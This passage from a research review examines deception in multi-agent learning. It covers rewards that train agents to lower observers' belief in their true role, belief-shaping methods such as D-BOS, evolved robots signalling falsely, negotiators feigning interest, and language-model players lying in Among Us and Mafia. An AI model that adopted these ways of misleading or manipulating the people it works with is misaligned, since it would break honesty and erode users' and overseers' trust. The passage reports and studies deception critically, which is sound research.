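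The two methods agree here because both depend on the gap between red's policy and the policy averaged over both colours. Strouse and colleagues penalise this gap, and red's average bonus against an observer who knows its policy is minus the same gap. The gap can't be negative, so the average bonus can't be positive. With red's ordinary policy, for example, the average is 0.8 × (−0.47) + 0.2 × 0.92, or about −0.19. Red can raise this to zero by imitating green, but can make it positive only if the observer is wrong about red's policy or about what red can see.

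### What the bonuses add up to

If the observer starts each turn with the belief it held at the end of the last one, each bonus is the logarithm of the belief before the action minus the logarithm of the belief after it. Over a whole game, the bonuses therefore add up to the logarithm of the initial belief minus the logarithm of the final belief.

| Turn | Action | Observer's probability of red afterwards | Bonus | Total so far |
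|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gather | 0.20 | +0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Gather | 0.06 | +1.22 | 2.14 |
| 3 | Approach | 0.20 | −1.22 | 0.92 |
| 4 | Approach | 0.50 | −0.92 | 0 |

The intermediate beliefs cancel out, so that without discounting:

sum of bonuses = ln(observer's initial probability of the true role) − ln(observer's final probability of the true role)

The total therefore rewards only a low final belief in the truth. Red gains nothing overall from a disguise that fails near the end, even if it worked when it mattered. For instance, if red deceives the guards, reaches the general and then shoots in full view, it loses the bonuses it earned on the way.

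Under this formula, each tenfold fall in the observer's belief earns another 2.3, so lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 earns as much as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05. The agent earns this even when the fall doesn't change the observer's behaviour, as with an observer who already stopped guarding the target at 0.1. The bonus also doesn't depend on which false role the observer believes in, although in Rescue the General, passing for a blue soldier might bring red close to the general while passing for a lumberjack might not. Dead players drop out of the calculation, so red keeps whatever it has earned from an observer who dies before learning the truth.

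Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, call the bonus "myopic" because the program calculates it separately at each step. The calculation is myopic, but an agent trained to maximise its total reward will still accept a penalty now in return for a larger bonus later. Their stronger objection is that the bonus rewards concealment whether or not it helps the agent win. In their test in the same game, red won less often with the bonus than without it.

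Discounting changes the result slightly. Aitchison and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 turns later counts for only 37% as much. If red gathers once and gives itself away 100 turns later, it keeps 63% of the bonus, or about 0.58. A long deception therefore earns more reward than a short one, even if the observer eventually learns the truth.

The terms of the sum can also fail to cancel out if the observer's beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule from one turn to the next. If the observer forgot everything and returned to 0.5 after each action, red could collect 0.92 for every load of wood without losing it later. Aitchison and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the observer's belief, and nothing forces its successive estimates to be consistent with Bayes' rule.

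### Would a fairer bonus still teach deception?

Work on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn, explains why the final belief matters so much. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated bicycle rider that earned a reward for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it was paid each time it moved closer and never charged for moving away. A standard remedy, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, gives every situation a score, called its potential. The agent then earns the increase in potential at each step and loses any decrease:

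shaping reward = γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before the step)

Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the logarithm of the observer's belief in the true role, this expression equals the deception bonus. Red also earns no net bonus by alternating between approaching and gathering.

In a game that ends, however, the potential of the final situation doesn't cancel. The agent can influence this term, so the term can change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues describe a correction that sets the potential to zero at the end of each game. In the running example, red would have to give back all its remaining bonus after the last turn. Its total bonus would then depend only on the observer's initial belief, which red can't affect, so the bonus would give red no reason to prefer one policy to another. Earlier work that Forbes and colleagues cite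 shows that potentials based on the situation and the time also leave the equilibria of games with several agents unchanged.

A designer who wants red to win could use the corrected bonus as a hint during training. Red might then discover a useful disguise sooner, but it would keep the disguise only if it helped to win. A designer who wants red to deceive even when this doesn't help has to leave the final term in place. Aitchison and colleagues left it in and asked whether a larger bonus might make agents deceive even when this hurts their main objective. In the running example, any weight above 0.72 has this effect if the observer is naive and never acts on its belief.

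The same kind of reward can also encourage honesty. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a speaker based on how much each message changes the probability that the other crewmates assign to the true imposter, so crewmates are rewarded for making the truth more believable. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* introduces belief misalignment, a measure of how far a speaker's statements move a listener's beliefs away from the truth on the features the listener cares about. The measure divides the total by the number of statements, so a conversation doesn't score higher just for being long.

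### Training with a network that is later thrown away

Each player in Aitchison and colleagues' experiments has two neural networks. The policy network takes only the player's own observations as input, and outputs a probability for each action under each of the three roles. Training adjusts only the output for the player's actual role, but the other outputs show what the same player would do in a different role.

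The prediction network estimates the other players' roles and actions, and their predictions about its own player. It learns from the true roles and from the outputs of the other players' networks, which a real opponent would not share. An earlier version tried to predict everything the other players had seen, but the final version predicts their action probabilities directly, which takes less computation and avoids irrelevant details.

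Aitchison and colleagues say that direct prediction relaxes the assumption that everyone knows each role's policy, but they acknowledge that training still needs the current policies as targets. The prediction network therefore keeps learning about red's latest disguise. Once it predicts that disguise accurately, the bonus for it shrinks, as in the running example.

To calculate red's bonus, the program adds up the estimates for the living players. It leaves out a random 90% of the estimates for players who can't see red, because these added a lot of noise. It keeps the rest because a player who didn't see an action may still find evidence of it later, such as a dead body, although the model doesn't represent these delayed discoveries. The program then limits each bonus to between −20 and 20, because an action that the observer thought red would never take could otherwise earn an infinite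 bonus. Finally, it rescales the bonuses and phases them in over the first 10 million interactions, so that red can learn the game first.

The bonus had a weight of 0.5, which can't be compared with the 0.72 in the running example because it applies after the rescaling. In early tests, the bonus made up about a quarter of the agents' reward. Aitchison and colleagues kept this share low so that red would keep trying to win.

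After training, each player acts on its policy network alone, without the prediction network. The red player keeps a memory of what it has seen but no separate estimate of what anyone believes. Whatever it learned about misleading blue soldiers is now part of its policy, and if it meets observers who interpret actions differently, it has no prediction network to detect the difference.

### Did the blue players know less?

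Aitchison and colleagues trained the agents in four runs with the bonus for red and four without it. The runs otherwise differed only in their random seeds. Each run lasted 300 million interactions and took five days on four graphics cards. In half of the training games, the program removed a player from a randomly chosen team before the start, because otherwise one team sometimes became so dominant that the others stopped improving.

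At the end of training, the blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 (±0.08) to other players' true roles when red had received the bonus, and 0.707 (±0.07) when it had not. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew only its own role and the size of each team would score 0.659. They conclude that deceptive red players left the blue team worse informed than if it had seen nothing of the game.

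The data don't establish this. The 95% confidence intervals for both groups include 0.659, running from 0.537 to 0.697 for the deceptive group and from 0.637 to 0.777 for the other. The difference between the groups, 0.09, is also uncertain, because its margin of error is about 0.11 if the groups are independent.

The figure of 0.659 is also hard to reconcile with the game. These averages are geometric, which means that the program averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so one badly wrong guess lowers the result a lot. A blue player has five companions, of whom three are blue, one is red and one is green. If it relies on these numbers alone, it gives the true role a probability of 0.6 for each blue companion and 0.2 for each of the other two, and it is certain of its own role:

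(1 × 0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/6) ≈ 0.45

The published figure results if four companions share one role and the fifth has another:

(1 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2)^(1/6) ≈ 0.66

If 0.45 is the right baseline, blue players did better than counting in both groups, and the bonus at most reduced their advantage.

The averages also combine beliefs about every player, so they don't show what the blue players thought of red. If the whole drop from 0.707 to 0.617 came from beliefs about red, who is one player in six, the typical probability that blue gave to red's true role would have fallen by more than half. But the blue players may also have become worse at recognising one another.

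### Did red win more often?

To compare the two groups, Aitchison and colleagues had agents from each run play 16 games against opponents from each of the eight runs, and repeated this every 10 million interactions. When agents train against each other, their scores can stay flat while both sides improve, a common problem that this method avoids.

By the end, red averaged −7.21 (±0.58) if it had trained with the bonus and −8.71 (±0.04) if it had not, and these intervals don't overlap. If every game had ended with the general either dead or rescued, red would have won about one game in 7 with the bonus and one in 16 without it. Some games may have run out of time, which would change these figures. Red still lost most of the time, and the advantage appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceptive opponents but eventually did about equally well. Aitchison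 and colleagues call the effect on scores minor.

It is also unclear whether deception caused the improvement. The bonus might, for example, have made red keep its distance from blue soldiers and live longer. A third group, trained with an equally large bonus for something unrelated to beliefs, would have helped separate these explanations.

### What players did without a bonus

The program recorded the bonus that every player would have earned, including those that never received it. Red players trained with the bonus learned to collect a lot of it, but red players trained without it did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less useful to red in this scenario than they expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to discover.

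The blue players acted honestly in both groups, as expected, because they have to recognise one another to move the general. The green player started out honest but, surprisingly, became more and more deceptive, even though it received no reward for deception and its score depends only on trees. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pose as green, so blue soldiers became hostile to anyone who seemed green, and green had to avoid being identified to survive.

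Part of the change could also come from how the bonus measures deception. In the running example, green's average bonus is −0.19 while red follows its ordinary policy. If red starts to gather 80% of the time, green's average bonus rises to 0 even though green behaves exactly as before, because its honest behaviour no longer identifies it. A recording of green's actions could settle the question by showing whether green harvested differently once red began to imitate it. Aitchison and colleagues also note that their model assumes a single deceptive team, so it would need extending if green had become a second one.

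### How the method differs from earlier work

Strouse and colleagues' method and Aitchison and colleagues' method both train agents to take future opportunities into account, although Aitchison and colleagues present this as a difference between the two. They consider Strouse and colleagues' work the most similar to their own, but say that including deception in the reward lets their agent account for future opportunities to deceive. Strouse and colleagues also add their information term to the reward at every step, and their agent learns from the sum of its future rewards, including that term. They state that this steers the agent towards later situations in which it can hide or share information.

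The real differences lie elsewhere:

| | Information charge | Deception bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Observer during training | None needed | Other players, whose predictions the program can read |
| What the observer has already learned | Ignored | Included |
| Actions that nobody sees | Charged in full | Mostly left out |
| Best average result against an observer who knows the policy | 0 | 0 |
| Best average result against an observer with the wrong idea of the policy | 0 | Above 0 |

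The last row describes what a deceiver can gain from an observer's mistakes. The information charge doesn't depend on any actual observer, so it can't reward an agent for exploiting those mistakes.

Other differences between Rescue the General and earlier work are better supported. Ettinger and Jehiel's theory of deception covers two players who both see every action, while Rescue the General has six players who see different things. DeepRole infers hidden roles in Avalon without any reward for deception. The route planners of the time, such as Masters and Sardina's, needed a map and assumed that everything was visible.

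The comparison with hypergames is weaker. A hypergame requires players to disagree about the game itself. Aitchison and colleagues say their game can count as one because the players don't know one another's roles, but poker players don't know one another's cards and still agree on what game they are playing. The assumption that everyone knows each role's policy also leaves little room for such disagreement, although the players' different views of the map can still lead them to different conclusions about what is happening.

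### Paying for accurate predictions instead

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reward agents for predicting what others believe. The closer an agent's predictions are to the others' beliefs, true or false, the larger its reward. During training, the program reads those beliefs from the other agents' networks. Because prediction accuracy is part of the reward, an agent also learns to seek situations in which others' beliefs are easy to predict.

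In one test, a team of agents and an adversary moved around a simple two-dimensional world with two landmarks, one of which was the target. The team had information about its members' distance from the target, while the adversary had to infer which landmark was the target from their movements. The team scored more when one of its members was near the target and the adversary was far away.

| Who received the extra reward | Team's average score | Adversary's average score |
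|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

All the agents in the table had learned to state their own beliefs about the target. The extra reward helped whichever side received it, so it was useful both for misleading opponents and for resisting deception. Team members with the reward usually spread out over the landmarks and sometimes swapped places, while an adversary with it moved to a landmark more quickly and decisively. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from five training runs per condition in a single simple task.

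An agent in this experiment received the same reward for correctly predicting a belief whether the belief was true or false, so any incentive to mislead the adversary came from the task reward.

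## Does deception appear when only winning is rewarded?

An agent rewarded only for winning may learn to mislead others if doing so helps it win more often. Some of the earliest evidence comes from robots whose controllers evolved by artificial selection.

### Robots that light up away from the food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources glow red, and a robot can tell them apart only at close range. It gains a point for every twentieth of a second it spends at the food and loses a point for the same time at the poison. It can also switch on a blue light that the other robots can see, and doing so uses up nothing. Only eight robots fit around the food, so a robot that attracts others there may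 get pushed out.

Each robot's neural network turns ten sensor readings directly into movement and a decision about the light. An artificial genome, initially random, sets the strength of the network's connections. After each generation, the program recombines and mutates the genomes of the most successful fifth of the robots. The score counts only food and poison, so the program never rewards a signal for being true or false.

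The researchers compared colonies of clones with colonies of unrelated robots. They also compared selecting the best individual robots with selecting every robot from the best colonies. They ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations.

| Colony | Selection | Where robots used the light | Colony's score compared with robots without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near the food (12 runs) or the poison (8 runs) | Higher |
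| Clones | Best individuals | Near the food or the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near the food or the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from the food | Lower |

In the first three cases, the robots usually moved towards a light that marked food and away from one that marked poison. In the last case, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, but in 17 of those runs they still moved towards blue light.

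Floreano and colleagues suggest this happened in two stages. At first the robots flashed at random, but most of the blue light came from the food because they gathered there, so robots that followed the light ate more. Once the others were following blue light, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by lighting up elsewhere.

The arena and the scoring were the same in all four cases, so whether the robots signalled honestly depended on whose success counted. The networks had no model of what other robots believed. If the suggested explanation is right, selection favoured the misplaced light because of its effect on the other robots. That comes close to meeting the causal test for intention described earlier, though the test would apply to the selection process as a whole rather than to any single robot.

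### Hiding the food without faking it

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) returned to unrelated robots under individual selection in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first forced the robots to flash at random half the time. Blue light soon became brighter near the food, and after nine generations the robots were moving towards the light. This supports the first stage of the earlier explanation.

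They then let the robots' use of the light evolve. The information the light gave about the food's direction peaked at generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations, as robots evolved to keep their lights off near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there, but 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time.

The light always gave some information about where the food was. As it became less informative, robots followed it less, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. The pressure to stop lighting up near food therefore weakened before the light became completely uninformative.

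The robots also remained slightly attracted to blue light, which could still have helped them find food. Robots at the food had their lights on about 12% of the time on average. If eight robots were there and the other two had their lights on 40% of the time, an average of 0.96 lights would be on at the food (8 × 0.12) and 0.8 elsewhere (2 × 0.4). Slightly more light would therefore come from the food, even though each robot there was less likely to have its light on.

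In that example, the robots hide true information by dimming an accurate cue. To give false information, they would have to make the light brighter away from the food, and robots that followed it would lose points. Selection should eventually stop robots from following such a signal. In the 2007 experiment, the robots' attraction to blue light fell significantly over the last 200 generations, so the false signal may have been losing its effect.

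### Feigned interest in a negotiation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported deception in programs that negotiated in English. Two negotiators divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each knows only what the items are worth to itself, and both score zero if they fail to agree.

The program first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It then practised against a fixed copy of this first version, with its own negotiating score as the reward. A separate technique, called rollouts, let it plan ahead. Before each message, it generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score.

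In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, while four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. It offered a person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The program scored 10 out of 10 and the person 6. Because the program had first asked for the books, giving them up looked like a concession.

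Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. But they did not count the cases or compare them with what the imitating program did. They say that the people in the training data were generally honest, but some may have feigned interest too. The agents may have learned only that opening with a large demand leads to better deals. An agent could predict its partner's replies because the same network generated both sides of the conversation, but it kept no separate estimate of what the partner believed.

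| Program | Score against the imitating program | Score against people | People's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The program with both techniques outscored the people it negotiated with, but it scored no higher against them than the imitating program did. It tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on its practice partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

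### Hidden Agenda: an impostor among crewmates

In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a game of hidden teams that resembles Among Us. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship, and one impostor tries to stop them with a short-range freezing beam. A vote starts every 200 steps, or immediately if another crewmate sees the impostor use the beam. Players can't talk, but they see one another's votes and can change their own for 25 steps. Anyone who receives at least half of the final votes is out of the game.

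Winners get 4 points and losers lose 4. Crewmates also get smaller rewards for handling fuel, and the impostor gets them for freezing crewmates, so the agents don't learn purely from winning, but they get no reward for deception itself.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent, ten times each. The first used a standard learning method. The second also practised predicting who the impostor was, and part of its network, active only during training, could see the true roles. The impostor came to win mostly by freezing crewmates in all ten runs with the standard agents and in five with the second kind. In the other five, crewmates won mostly by voting (three runs) or by collecting fuel (two runs).

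Some crewmates learned to work in pairs, and partners tended to vote the same way. In some runs, the impostor learned to freeze only isolated crewmates. This hides the attack from the other players, but it also avoids an immediate vote, which would interrupt the impostor's hunt regardless of what anyone believed.

In one recorded game, the impostor stayed close to a crewmate, tried to freeze it and failed. The group then voted out the crewmate. Kopparapu and colleagues think the other players could not tell which of the two had fired and which had witnessed it. The impostor benefited from a false belief, but the game doesn't show that the impostor had learned to create one.

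The researchers did not measure deception directly. The best indirect evidence is how well the crewmates' networks could identify the impostor. The networks improved early in the runs that crewmates went on to win, but by the end they were about equally good whichever of the three outcomes the run had. The researchers presume that the impostor had improved too, which would fit with it learning to blend in.

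Kopparapu and colleagues also observed that the losing side won too rarely to learn a counter-strategy. An impostor that can win by force gains little from learning to deceive, so deception may appear only once observers are good enough at detecting it. This could help explain why red players in Rescue the General did not learn to deceive without a bonus.

### Shaping what an opponent learns

Ordinary training adjusts an agent's policy as though the other agents' policies were fixed. In opponent shaping, an agent also accounts for how its behaviour affects what the others learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA.

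Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner increases:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (slope of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, and η is the opponent's learning rate. The step depends on how the first agent behaves. LOLA differentiates through the step, meaning that it includes this dependence when it calculates how to change θ₁.

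For example, suppose that red gains 1 point for approaching and 5 whenever the observer leaves the target. The observer gains half a point for leaving while red gathers and loses half a point for leaving while red approaches. If red gathers with probability x, the observer's probability of leaving changes by η(x − 0.5) at its next learning step, where η is its learning rate. An ordinary red learner accounts only for the point it loses by gathering, so it gathers less. With η = 0.3, a LOLA learner calculates that raising x by 0.1 loses 0.1 points now but raises the observer's probability of leaving by 0.03, which is worth 0.15 points, so it gathers more.

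Shaping can also lead to cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating when the other cooperates and defecting when it defects, even though each agent was trained to maximize only its own reward.

LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes the opponent learns naively. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape their opponent but don't allow for being shaped themselves. If both agents use LOLA, each is wrong about the other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also traces LOLA's failures to agents acting as if the opponent will comply, and restores a term that the original method dropped.

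### Shaping what an observer believes

LOLA influences what opponents learn over many games, but an observer in a hidden-role game also updates its beliefs within a single game. Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), developed by Sane and colleagues, therefore shapes the observer's belief instead of the opponent's learning parameters. With two roles, that belief is a single number, whereas a neural network may have many thousands of parameters.

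They write Bayes' rule in a form that is easy to differentiate:

new belief = softmax(log-probability of the action under each role + log of the old belief)

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number, which undoes the logarithms, and then divides each result by the total. This gives the same beliefs as the ordinary rule. The program can chain several updates together and calculate how a small change in red's policy would alter the final belief.

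The agent must also learn which observer beliefs lead to reward. A second network, the belief critic, learns to predict the remaining task reward from the agent's own observation and its estimate of every observer's belief. In the two-turn game, where red gets 2 points if the observer leaves, the critic would learn that a belief of 0.2 is worth 2 points and a belief of 0.8 is worth nothing. If the observer were instead an ally who gave the prize only to agents it recognised as red, the critic would learn the opposite. Whether red should conceal or reveal itself therefore depends on the task reward.

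During training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play, applies *k* belief updates and uses the critic to estimate the value of the resulting beliefs. It then adds a correction to the ordinary training step that shifts red's policy in the direction that would have raised this value.

The correction does less than this description suggests. It keeps the recorded actions fixed and accounts for how the observer's belief would have differed if red's policy had made them more or less likely. Suppose red gathered wood and benefits when the observer's belief in red is low. If red gathered less often in general, this load of wood would have been better evidence of green, so the correction makes red less likely to gather. If red approached instead, the correction makes it less likely to approach, for the same reason. With red's ordinary policy and a value that falls in a straight line as the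 belief rises, the two effects cancel out on average. Red then has to learn which action is the better disguise from the ordinary training step. This may be one reason Sane and colleagues found that the shaping signal could be small or noisy compared with the rest of the training.

### How errors build up

The agent can't see an observer's belief, so it has to estimate how each action looked to that observer. The simpler version of D-BOS uses the agent's own view of the game for every observer. The other version adds a network that predicts what each observer thinks the agent can see.

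Sane and colleagues prove that after *k* steps, the error in the estimated belief, summed over all roles, is at most 2*k* times the largest error in any single step's log-probabilities. If that largest single-step error is 0.05 and there are two roles, the estimated probability of red can be wrong by up to 0.15 after three steps and 0.25 after five.

They also give an upper limit on the resulting error in the training correction. Part of this limit grows with the square of *k*, so going from three steps to five multiplies that part by about 2.8. The limit also rises steeply when the observer is nearly certain about a role. If the smallest probability in its belief falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the limit becomes 100 times as high. These are worst cases, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

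### Did belief shaping win more games?

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS against training on task reward alone and against training with Aitchison and colleagues' deception bonus. They used Rescue the General and a five-player version of Avalon without Merlin. The table gives the win rates of red and of the spies, with standard errors.

| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
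| Deception bonus | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, predicted views | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps, predicted views | – | 0.507 ± 0.012 |

In Rescue the General, red won about twice as often with three-step shaping as with plain training, but the difference of 0.104 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14 (if the runs are independent). With five steps, red won less often than with plain training. Sane and colleagues attribute this drop to accumulated errors, which would fit their theory, since the game's images make observers' views hard to estimate.

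The strongest result is for Avalon with predicted views. The three one-step runs won 49%, 53% and 65% of games, while the best run with plain training won 40%. Three runs are very few, and the improvement seems to come mainly from predicting what each observer sees, because one-step shaping without these predictions did about as well as plain training. Sane and colleagues' best result used a single step, although they say that Avalon demonstrates the need for planning several steps ahead.

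In a third game, where agents collected coins and the shaping agent's role changed every episode, belief shaping made little difference.

Sane and colleagues evaluated each agent against opponents that had trained alongside it, so a red player might win more often because its blue opponents had learned badly. They acknowledge that they don't know how it would do against unfamiliar opponents. Aitchison and colleagues had reduced this problem by also testing agents against opponents from other runs.

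### Why did the bonus do worse than no bonus?

The deception bonus lowered the average win rate in both games. Sane and colleagues argue that it makes agents so unnaturally cautious that observers easily detect them by reasoning about what the agents are trying to hide.

The win rates don't establish this explanation. The bonus may instead be such a strong incentive to hide that red hides successfully but neglects the general. Observers should become more certain that the agent is red under the first explanation, but less certain under the second, even though red wins less. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare the observers' beliefs about red with and without the bonus.

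The bonus may not do any harm. In Avalon, the three runs with the bonus won 44%, 15% and 14% of games, and the best of them beat every run with plain training. In Rescue the General, the difference of 0.054 is only a little larger than its standard error.

Aitchison and colleagues found a small advantage for the bonus in Rescue the General, but only at the end of runs of 300 million interactions. The new runs lasted 150 million steps. If both papers count steps the same way, the new runs may have ended before the advantage could appear. Red's results also depend heavily on when they are measured, because its performance eventually dropped under every method as blue learned to win.

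### When deception is too hard to discover

An agent can learn deception from task reward if small changes towards it already raise the reward. In the two-turn game, red scores 2 if it gathers first and 1 if it approaches. If it gathers first with probability *q*, its average score is 1 + *q*. Any increase in *q* raises that average, so red can learn the disguise through ordinary training.

Now suppose red has five turns, earns 1 point each time it approaches, and then wins 10 points if the observer has left. The observer initially gives red a probability of 0.5 and leaves only if that probability falls below 0.001, which takes five loads of wood in a row. Red's average score is then 5(1 − *q*) + 10*q*⁵.

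| Red's chance of gathering on each turn | Chance of five loads in a row | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 3.10 |
| 0.56 | 0.06 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 4.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.00 |

Red would score highest by gathering every time. But if its probability of gathering starts below about 0.56 and it improves its policy in small steps, it will learn to gather less and end up with 5 points. Its ordinary policy would produce the full disguise in only one game in 3,125.

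A red player in Rescue the General may have to keep up a disguise for many turns before it helps, which makes the disguise much harder to find by trial and error. By contrast, each small reduction in the robots' flashing near the food could bring a slight benefit. The negotiating program needed only one or two misleading messages, and its rollouts let it compare alternatives before sending one. DeepRole likewise calculated the reward other actions would have brought.

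D-BOS doesn't fully solve this problem, because its critic learns the value of beliefs from games the agent has played. A red agent that has never driven the observer's belief below 0.001 has no direct evidence that doing so wins a prize. A large enough deception bonus makes even the first load worthwhile, and a designer could phase out the bonus later in training so that red doesn't keep hiding when it should be trying to win.

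## Do language-model agents deceive by modelling what others believe?

The agents in earlier sections started from hand-written rules or untrained networks. A language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing, including many bluffs and excuses, before it plays its first game. It can therefore produce a misleading sentence without estimating what its listeners believe.

Suppose a red agent tells the observer that it spent the morning gathering wood. It may say this because accused players in its training text usually say something similar, or because it has worked out that the observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the agent being red and that an alibi will lower it. The statement is the same in both cases, so the difference would show only if the observer's belief changed. If the observer already thought the agent was green, an agent that tracked this belief might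 keep quiet, while one repeating a familiar pattern would offer its alibi anyway.

It is therefore worth asking separately whether an agent misleads others, whether this helps it win, and whether it tracks what they believe.

### Vague talk in Among Us

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, and crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. Llama 3.2 played all the roles, and the survivors spoke for three rounds before each vote.

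Another model, Gemini, then sorted the players' statements by type of deception. In a sample of 50, it agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

| Type | What the speaker does | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Says something vague that misleads without being false | 91.2% |
| Falsification | States something false | 2.2% |
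| Concealment | Leaves out a relevant fact | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | Produces missing or garbled text | 6.0% |

In a typical equivocation, a player said it had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. In the terms used earlier, this remark hides the true but does little to show the false.

The 91.2% figure probably overstates how much the impostors were trying to mislead. None of the published categories covers remarks that are vague but innocent, and the paper plots the same categories for crewmates, who had no reason to deceive. Some of the equivocation may just be Llama 3.2's usual phrasing.

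None of the types of deception predicted who won. Equivocation increased with the number of players voted out, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games in which more players are voted out also have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind, so the correlation could arise even if the impostors never became more evasive.

### Are models harder to see through than people?

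In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) measured deception by how well an outsider could detect it. They compared 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o players with 28 games among people, which other researchers had recorded. In Mafia, two secret killers try to outlast eight bystanders. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript, with the roles removed, and named two suspects. Kao and colleagues rated the deception as better when GPT-4-Turbo identified fewer killers.

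| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games where it named at least one killer | Human games where it named at least one killer |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All days | 52% | 59% |

Random guessing would succeed in about 38% of the GPT-4o games and 40% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people do.

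The evidence for this is weak. The overall gap of 6 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 7, even on the generous assumption that each day's transcript is a separate game. The paper reports no significance test. The order also reverses on day 4, though few games lasted that long.

The transcripts also differ in message length, which averaged 110 words for GPT-4o and 6 for humans. A killer is also hard to pick out if the bystanders sound like it, and in the GPT-4o transcripts one model wrote every part. The detector therefore measures how much killers differ from bystanders, which depends on how both write.

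The two studies don't conflict. Vague answers may make a killer hard to identify from a transcript but still do little to help win a game. Neither study measured how a statement changed the beliefs of the players who heard it.

### Newer models and checkable lies

Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o both date from 2024. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, in 270 games similar to Among Us, each with five crew members and one impostor. The game software logged where each player was at every moment. GPT-5.5 extracted the factual claims from each discussion, and a fixed set of rules checked them against the log. A human reviewer agreed with 199 of 200 sampled results.

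About 22% of the impostors' checkable claims were false. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% in Milkowski and Weninger's games, because Yuan and colleagues counted only claims that could be checked against a log, which excludes many vague remarks.

False claims can be mistakes rather than lies. Crew members had nothing to gain from lying about where they had been or whom they had seen, yet 15% of their checkable claims about these things were false. So some of the impostors' false claims were presumably mistakes as well.

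Yuan and colleagues call the impostors' deception crude because only 1.3% of their false claims were near misses, such as saying "I was there the whole time" after a brief visit. But an outright lie can work if nobody can contradict it. For example, an impostor who was alone in the storeroom can safely claim to have been alone in the kitchen if the kitchen was empty. A deceiver that tracked beliefs would choose its lies based on what the other players had seen, which the log-based score leaves out. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how convincing a lie is would require opponents who respond to it.

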